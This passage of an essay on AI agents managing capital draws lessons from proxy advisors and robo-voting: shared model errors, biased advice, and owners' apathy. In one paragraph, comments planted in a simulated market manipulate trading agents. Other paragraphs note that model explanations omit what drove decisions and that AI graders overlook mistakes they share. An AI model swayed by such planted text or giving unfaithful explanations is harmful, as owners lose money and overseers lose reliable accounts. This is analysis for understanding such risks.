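The obvious objection to A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AI systems accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, perhaps with less economic damage than from taxing people, since an AI system may not respond to a tax by working less. People would also keep the vote, and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or to allow an A-corp to grow only as it built up a record of good behavior.

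This is a good answer to the worry about inequality but a weaker one to the worry about control. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might pay agents a kind of salary by letting them use some company assets for their own goals. That would be the kind of leak Millidge describes, but with the owner's consent.

The answer also relies on governments still responding to voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would, because a state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens. A rule tying a company's size to its record would be much like Norway's cap on external managers, but legislators would have to pass it while voters could still make them do so.

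## Which lessons from mechanized voting still apply?

Owners of AI-managed capital can copy some safeguards from mechanized voting, but they may also repeat its mistakes. Mechanized voting has run into five problems since the late 1980s. A few advisors came to decide for many owners. Their advice may have leaned towards people who put pressure on them, and companies learned what the advisors liked to see. Managers bought advice and used it to meet a legal duty, and most investors ignored the chance to choose how their shares were voted. Each problem should return in AI-managed capital wherever the same causes are present.

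### A few judges for many owners

ISS and Glass Lewis together have over 90% of the market for proxy advice. Matsusaka and Shu think some funds choose ISS mainly because its size lets it submit votes cheaply, and the advice comes with that service. In their data for 2004 to 2017, the two firms' customers cast over 90% of their votes as their advisor recommended. Many of those votes would have been the same without advice, since advisors and funds both usually back management. But 16.5% of ISS's customers and 8.3% of Glass Lewis's followed the recommendations more than 99% of the time.

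ISS still seems to influence votes. *Staying Alive*, a memo from the consulting firm Teneo (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026), compares votes at S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026. Pay plans that ISS opposed got 28 percentage points less support on average than those it backed, up from 26 points in 2025. Westcott reported the opposite trend for pay votes. The wider gap doesn't prove that ISS's influence grew, because ISS opposed fewer plans than the year before, and those plans may have been worse.

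A dominant advisor's mistake reaches all its clients at once. AI-managed capital has the same weakness if most agents run on a few models, or if different models make the same mistakes. Most agents will probably run on a few models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that put one provider at 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and three providers at 88% of what businesses spend on models.

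Different models also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing at random would have picked the same one a third of the time. On average, pairs of models did so about 60% of the time. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

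Newer work shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone who knew which model was best would therefore have done better to ask it alone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found shared mistakes between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's models, but on so few questions that chance could explain them. Some wrong answers are also tempting, and a group of human experts might well make the same mistakes.

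Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested trading directly. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that a share's mispricing explained. What remained, such as a reaction to recent price movements, was correlated between models. The variance of the average across *N* agents is then

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

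where *σ*² is the variance for one model and *ρ* is the average correlation between models. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimate *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Suppose the invented fund split its money among 20 agents that all used different models. The typical size of these unexplained trades, averaged over the fund, would fall by about 29%. If the models were independent, it would fall by 78%.

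More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs of models, though, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Agreement wasn't always harmful. In a simulated market, prices stayed closer to a share's true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, because the view the agents shared was correct.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that relying on a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. Their main example is hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who gets hired but not how many people do. They also point out that one algorithm built by combining many others can do at least as well as the separate ones, though they aren't sure anyone can build it in practice. The Colombian result suggests that a simple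 majority vote isn't enough. The hiring argument also doesn't transfer well to trading, because when every agent sells the same share, its price falls for all of them.

### Shared views and shared rules

Kohli's simulation gives an idea of how much damage shared views would do. It covers AI agents that manage ordinary clients' savings, each of which forms a view, checks its risk and trades. However many clients there are, their views vary only as much as those of a small number of independent investors:

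$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho_x + (1-\rho_x)H]}$$

Here *h* is the part of the variation in views that comes from each client's circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. *ρₓ* is the part of the models' views that all providers share, set at 0.48. *H* measures market concentration and runs from near 0 for many small providers to 1 for a monopoly. At the current figure for chatbots, 0.66, millions of clients amount to about 2.0 independent investors. Even with countless small providers, the number would rise only to 3.5.

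However, these shared views mostly moved money between stocks. Market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules, such as one that halves a client's exposure after a 15% loss, and from agents trading more when markets moved. Spreading clients over more providers changed the worst market-wide losses by only 0.2%. Varying the rules' settings, spreading trades over several days and curbing the agents' combined trading reduced those losses by 63%.

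These results come from one researcher's model and depend on its assumptions about how agents trade. If they are correct, the closest match to a proxy advisor's benchmark policy would be a default risk setting that millions of owners never change. That would be fairly good news, since an owner can change a setting much more easily than find an AI model that reasons differently.

Agents can also crowd into the same choice when none of them has made a mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent jobs to two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In one test, nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a record showing that the recovered server worked. All nine chose it, although it could handle only six jobs, and the other server, which could have handled two, went unused.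 With two other models, agents spread out better when the researchers gave each one a different number without explaining why. Traders who all see the same bargain have a similar problem, because they push up its price by buying at the same time.

Giving every owner a separate agent doesn't solve this and can create new problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with teams in which each user had an agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Participation also fell as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took any action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

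The experiment tests coordination rather than shared mistakes, and teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value. Still, it shows that a common delegate can be useful when owners share something, as shareholders in the same company do. A proxy advisor may help them by giving thousands of scattered investors the same reason to oppose a bad pay plan. Breaking up a dominant advisor, or a dominant AI supplier, would therefore have a drawback as well as a benefit.

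### Advice that leans

In Matsusaka and Shu's comparison of advised and informed funds, Glass Lewis's advice generally moved votes in the same direction as a fund's own research did, while ISS's advice more often moved them in the opposite direction. This is odd because ISS is the market leader, so many funds were paying for advice that made their votes worse by their own standards.

Matsusaka and Shu offer an explanation, which they call a conjecture. The median fund family in their data held 0.08% of a company, so it gained almost nothing from voting well and mostly wanted someone to submit its votes cheaply. Shu estimates that ISS charged an average of about $161,000 for that service and $69,000 for advice alone. Socially responsible funds, which cast about 5% of the votes, cared much more about the recommendations, partly because other ISS customers would follow them automatically. ISS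 could please these funds without losing its other customers. In support of this, its advice usually moved votes in the direction socially responsible funds preferred.

If pressure caused the lean, the lean should change when the pressure does, and it may have done so recently. ISS backed 46% of shareholder proposals on social issues in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, according to Carter and colleagues. They attribute the fall to regulation and politics, including an executive order against proxy advisors in December 2025. The proposals may also have become less reasonable, so the figures don't prove that ISS gave in to pressure.

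ISS has another possible reason to be biased, because it sells consulting to companies whose proposals it also judges. ISS's *Form ADV Part 2A*, a disclosure document for clients, lists these companies under potential conflicts of interest. In its *Policy Regarding Disclosure of Significant Relationships for Governance and ESG Research Offerings* (2024), ISS says that it discloses relationships that may create a conflict and that a firewall separates the two businesses.

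In ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor?*, the finance professors Matthew Souther and Choonsik Lee describe a way to look for bias in a proxy advisor's recommendations. They gave a language model ISS's published guidelines and the text of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. The model agreed with ISS about 74% of the time. Cases where the model supported a proposal and ISS opposed it were significantly more common when the company had hired a governance consultant. Souther and Lee don't claim that anyone bought a recommendation. The consultant may have had no connection with ISS and may only have helped the company explain itself.

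They treat the model as neutral because it has no financial relationship with any of the companies. But the model was Meta's Llama, and Meta is a listed company that receives shareholder proposals. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same in OpenAI, so an agent built on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models may have to decide whether to buy shares in its supplier's largest backers. There seems to be no published evidence that any supplier has tilted a model to favor itself or its backers, but hardly anyone seems to have looked. Running the replay test described earlier with and without a company's name would be a reasonable start.

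AI-managed capital only partly meets the condition for this problem. ISS could lean without losing many clients because most of them didn't care how they voted, whereas owners care a great deal about returns. A large lean would show up in the results, and the supplier would lose customers. A small one might go unnoticed for months because it takes a long time to tell a steady loss from bad luck. Owners would also struggle to detect a lean in anything they can't measure, such as an agent's votes or its choice between two equally good suppliers.

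A second AI system is a weaker check on the first when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders gave less accurate models too much credit, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when the grader and the graded model came from the same company.

### Companies adapt to their judge

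An advisor that decides many votes also changes what companies put to a vote. David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal found in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015) that many companies changed their executive pay plans before the shareholder vote, in ways that proxy advisors were known to favor. Share prices fell slightly on average when companies announced the changes, which shows that investors expected the new plans to be worse but doesn't show whether they were. Matsusaka and Shu also cite a study by Felipe Cabezon that found proxy advisors had made pay contracts too uniform.

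Adaptation isn't always bad. When the fund manager State Street campaigned against boards on which fewer than 15% of directors were women, BlackRock and Vanguard joined in, and 495 American companies added at least one woman. *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) compares the effect to that of a government rule. Whether the effect was good depends on one's view of the rule, but the companies changed their boards, not just how they described them.

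Companies can get a better assessment from software by changing only their wording. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in company reports, and investors began to use it in programs that score a report's tone. Sean Cao and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023) that companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads then cut back on the listed words more than other companies did. They did not cut back in the same way on words that appeared only on an older, general-purpose list, which suggests they were writing for the programs and not just adopting a more positive tone.

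Companies are likely to adapt in this way when they can find out what an evaluator rewards and a favorable evaluation is worth the effort. AI-managed capital meets both conditions, probably more fully than voting does. Companies can already test their drafts on language models, and a favorable evaluation would attract buyers for their shares as well as votes.

Outsiders can also write text meant to influence the agents. Ross and colleagues repeated their market simulation with eight comments in every round, all claiming that the share's stated fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When AI agents did all the trading apart from the market maker's, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The proportion of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with ordinary mixed comments to between 42 and 68%, depending on the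 model. This is an extreme case, because the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, and real agents would see some contrary opinions. But anyone who could plant such comments could buy from the agents at too low a price.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that a single algorithm is too easy to game, and conclude that arguments of this kind count both for and against using one. That seems fair in hiring, where a candidate who learns what employers want may acquire a useful skill. But a trader who learns which sentence makes an agent sell has done nothing useful for the agent's owner. An owner can reduce this risk by telling the agent to give more weight to audited figures than to prose.

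### Meeting a duty by buying decisions

American law encouraged managers to vote, then gave them a reason to buy voting recommendations from other firms. After the Department of Labor's 1988 Avon letter on voting, the SEC's 2003 rule required investment advisers with voting authority to adopt written policies for voting in their clients' interest. This raised a problem for managers with conflicts of interest, such as one that runs a company's pension plan and also votes on its chief executive's pay. The SEC suggested that a manager could show that a vote wasn't the product of a conflict by following an independent firm's recommendations under a policy set in advance.

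In 2004, SEC staff answered questions from two proxy advisors, Egan-Jones and ISS, in no-action letters. In such a letter, the staff say they won't recommend enforcement against someone who acts as described. The staff accepted in the Egan-Jones letter that a proxy advisor could count as independent even if it also sold services to companies. In the ISS letter, they let managers review an advisor's procedures for handling conflicts instead of examining each conflict.

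Daly describes the letters as "something of a road map" for outsourcing. In Daly's account, the letters addressed managers' own conflicts of interest, but managers began outsourcing ordinary votes too, and the SEC was slow to step in. Managers came to see buying advice as a safe harbor from legal trouble and the cheapest way to vote on everything.

Daly is a critic of proxy advisors, and the letters can't be the whole explanation, because funds that own thousands of companies would have wanted help with voting anyway. SEC staff withdrew both letters in 2018, but robo-voting has stayed roughly level since 2013. Either the letters mattered less than Daly thinks, or the habit had become strong enough to continue without them.

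This problem arises when the law requires a decision, nobody can easily judge whether the decision was good, and buying a service counts as proof of care. It should therefore affect people who manage other people's money more than those who invest their own. A pension trustee might choose a well-known supplier's AI agent partly because nobody would criticize the choice. The SEC's December 2026 guidance leaves an adviser responsible for votes, but it doesn't cover trading. Clients can at least check investment results, but they have no comparable way to check votes.

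AI could make this problem worse in one respect. A proxy advisor's report takes work to write, so a file of reports is some evidence that a person studied the question. An AI agent can write a careful justification for each of the invented fund's 500,000 orders with almost no effort. A regulator who accepted these documents as proof of care would learn very little, especially since models' explanations often leave out what influenced their decisions.

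Daly also mentions a concern that managers who habitually follow one proxy advisor might legally count as a group. American law requires investors who act together to add up their stakes when they report holdings above 5%. If hundreds of managers left their trading to the same supplier's agent, regulators would have to decide whether those managers were acting together too.

### Owners who could have a say

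Vanguard, one of the largest index fund managers, has let some of its investors choose a voting policy since 2023. In September, Vanguard (2026) announced that 507,000 investors were taking part, more than six times as many as the year before. The program had also become available to far more people, so the increase doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden burst of interest. The figures for earlier years come from Vanguard (2025), and the latest number of eligible investors comes from Vanguard's February announcement (2026).

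| Year | Eligible investors | Investors who chose a policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% |

Participation has therefore barely risen as a share of those who could take part. In a Vanguard survey, 57% of investors had said they were interested in such programs, but only about $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion eligible took part in 2026, just under 4%. Of the participating money, 28% came from investors who chose the fund's own policy and so left the decision to the fund.

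Hart and colleagues attribute low participation to rational apathy. An investor with a small stake in a fund that owns 500 companies has almost no chance of changing any result, so it makes sense not to spend time on the question. Convenience helps a little. Investors with accounts at Vanguard itself, who can choose a policy on the same website where they see their holdings, were twice as likely to take part. Large institutions have staff to handle these choices, which may be why participation is much higher in BlackRock's program.

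Low participation may not be a failure. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) models a fund manager who knows something about whether a proposal is good, and investors who choose whether to delegate to the manager or vote themselves. If everyone wants the same outcome, offering this choice works well, because investors who know little delegate and those who know more vote. If investors disagree, those with strong views keep their votes even when they know nothing about the proposal, and the manager's knowledge has less effect. Managers who cast fewer votes also have less reason to do research. On this view, the 98% who never choose a policy may be helping the other investors, provided that the manager is well informed and shares their aims.

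The lesson about rational apathy applies fully to AI agents that manage pooled money, such as a pension fund's. A saver who could adjust the agent's instructions for their small part of the fund would also have to decide whether to spend effort now for very little effect later. The lesson applies less well to a sole owner, whose decision always determines the result, so apathy is not rational in the same way. But attention still takes time, and a sole owner may stop checking after a year of good returns.

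### Investor assemblies

Hart and colleagues think pass-through voting would disappoint even if more people took part, because investors can only choose from policies that others have written. Proxy advisors write several of these policies, so wider participation could give those firms more power. The AI representatives described earlier would not limit investors to a fixed set of policies, but they would still depend on investors to explain what they want.

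Their alternative is an investor assembly, modeled on the citizens' assemblies that some governments have used for subjects such as abortion and climate policy. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and several hundred members. A fund would draw members at random in a way that makes the group representative of its investors. It would pay the members, give them briefing material and let them question experts. After discussion, the members would decide or recommend how the fund should vote on environmental, social and political issues.

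An assembly deals with apathy by giving a few people a good reason to pay attention, because one member out of 100 has real influence on the result while one investor out of 22 million has practically none. It would also be cheaper than consulting every investor. Hart and colleagues would hold assemblies for a whole fund or group of funds, since holding one for each S&P 500 company would mean 500 a year.

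They argue that fund managers can't settle these questions by calculation, even if investors care only about returns. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all say they aim for long-term value, yet they voted the same way on only 31% of a hundred environmental and social resolutions filed between 2021 and 2023. Vanguard opposed 72% of them and State Street opposed 28%. This gap probably reflects different values as well as different forecasts.

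Assemblies have weaknesses too. People can decline to take part, so those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. Whoever picks the experts and sets the agenda also has a lot of influence, which is one of Hart and colleagues' complaints about pass-through voting. They argue that these problems are smaller than those of the alternatives and that good design can contain them. They cite juries and a Dutch pension fund that has tried a similar idea, but an American index fund with millions of investors would be a much larger test.

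An assembly could suit AI-managed capital better than it suits voting. It could settle the few questions that determine most of what an agent does, though it couldn't review the orders the agent places. Members of a pension fund could decide how much risk to take, which industries to avoid, and what losses should trigger a suspension. They would need to meet only once every year or two, and wouldn't have to understand how the agent works to say what they want from it. Someone would still have to translate their answers into a mandate, which always leaves gaps.

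### Where voting is a poor guide

Some conclusions that hold for voting would mislead an owner of AI-managed capital. A fund that dislikes one proxy advisor's opinions can buy another's or write a custom policy. Switching AI suppliers may change much less, because different models share many of the same mistakes.

A fund can decline to take a position on a vote, for instance by abstaining or mirror voting. Capital, however, always has to be held in some form, and even holding cash is a choice that can lose money to inflation.

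Mechanical delegation rarely changes the result of a vote, but the most dangerous lesson to borrow from this is that it is also harmless in managing capital. Robo-voters' share of the votes exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections. If the invented fund's software gets 300 of its 30,000 votes wrong, and the mistakes are spread evenly, only about six will fall in elections with margins that narrow. Even those six can change a result only if the other robo-voters make the same mistake.

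Funds that see little point in paying for good voting advice are behaving sensibly, since the winning margin usually absorbs a mistaken vote. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an investing agent, because every wrong order affects the owner's return. An owner who spent less on the agent for this reason would be saving money on the decisions that determine that return.

One small agent's trades are harmless to everyone else because they are too small to move prices noticeably, just as one fund's votes are harmless. But trades in the same direction add up from the first one, while votes have no effect on the result if they number fewer than the winning margin. In Kohli's simulation, halving the agents' share of the market reduced the worst market-wide losses by only about 28%.
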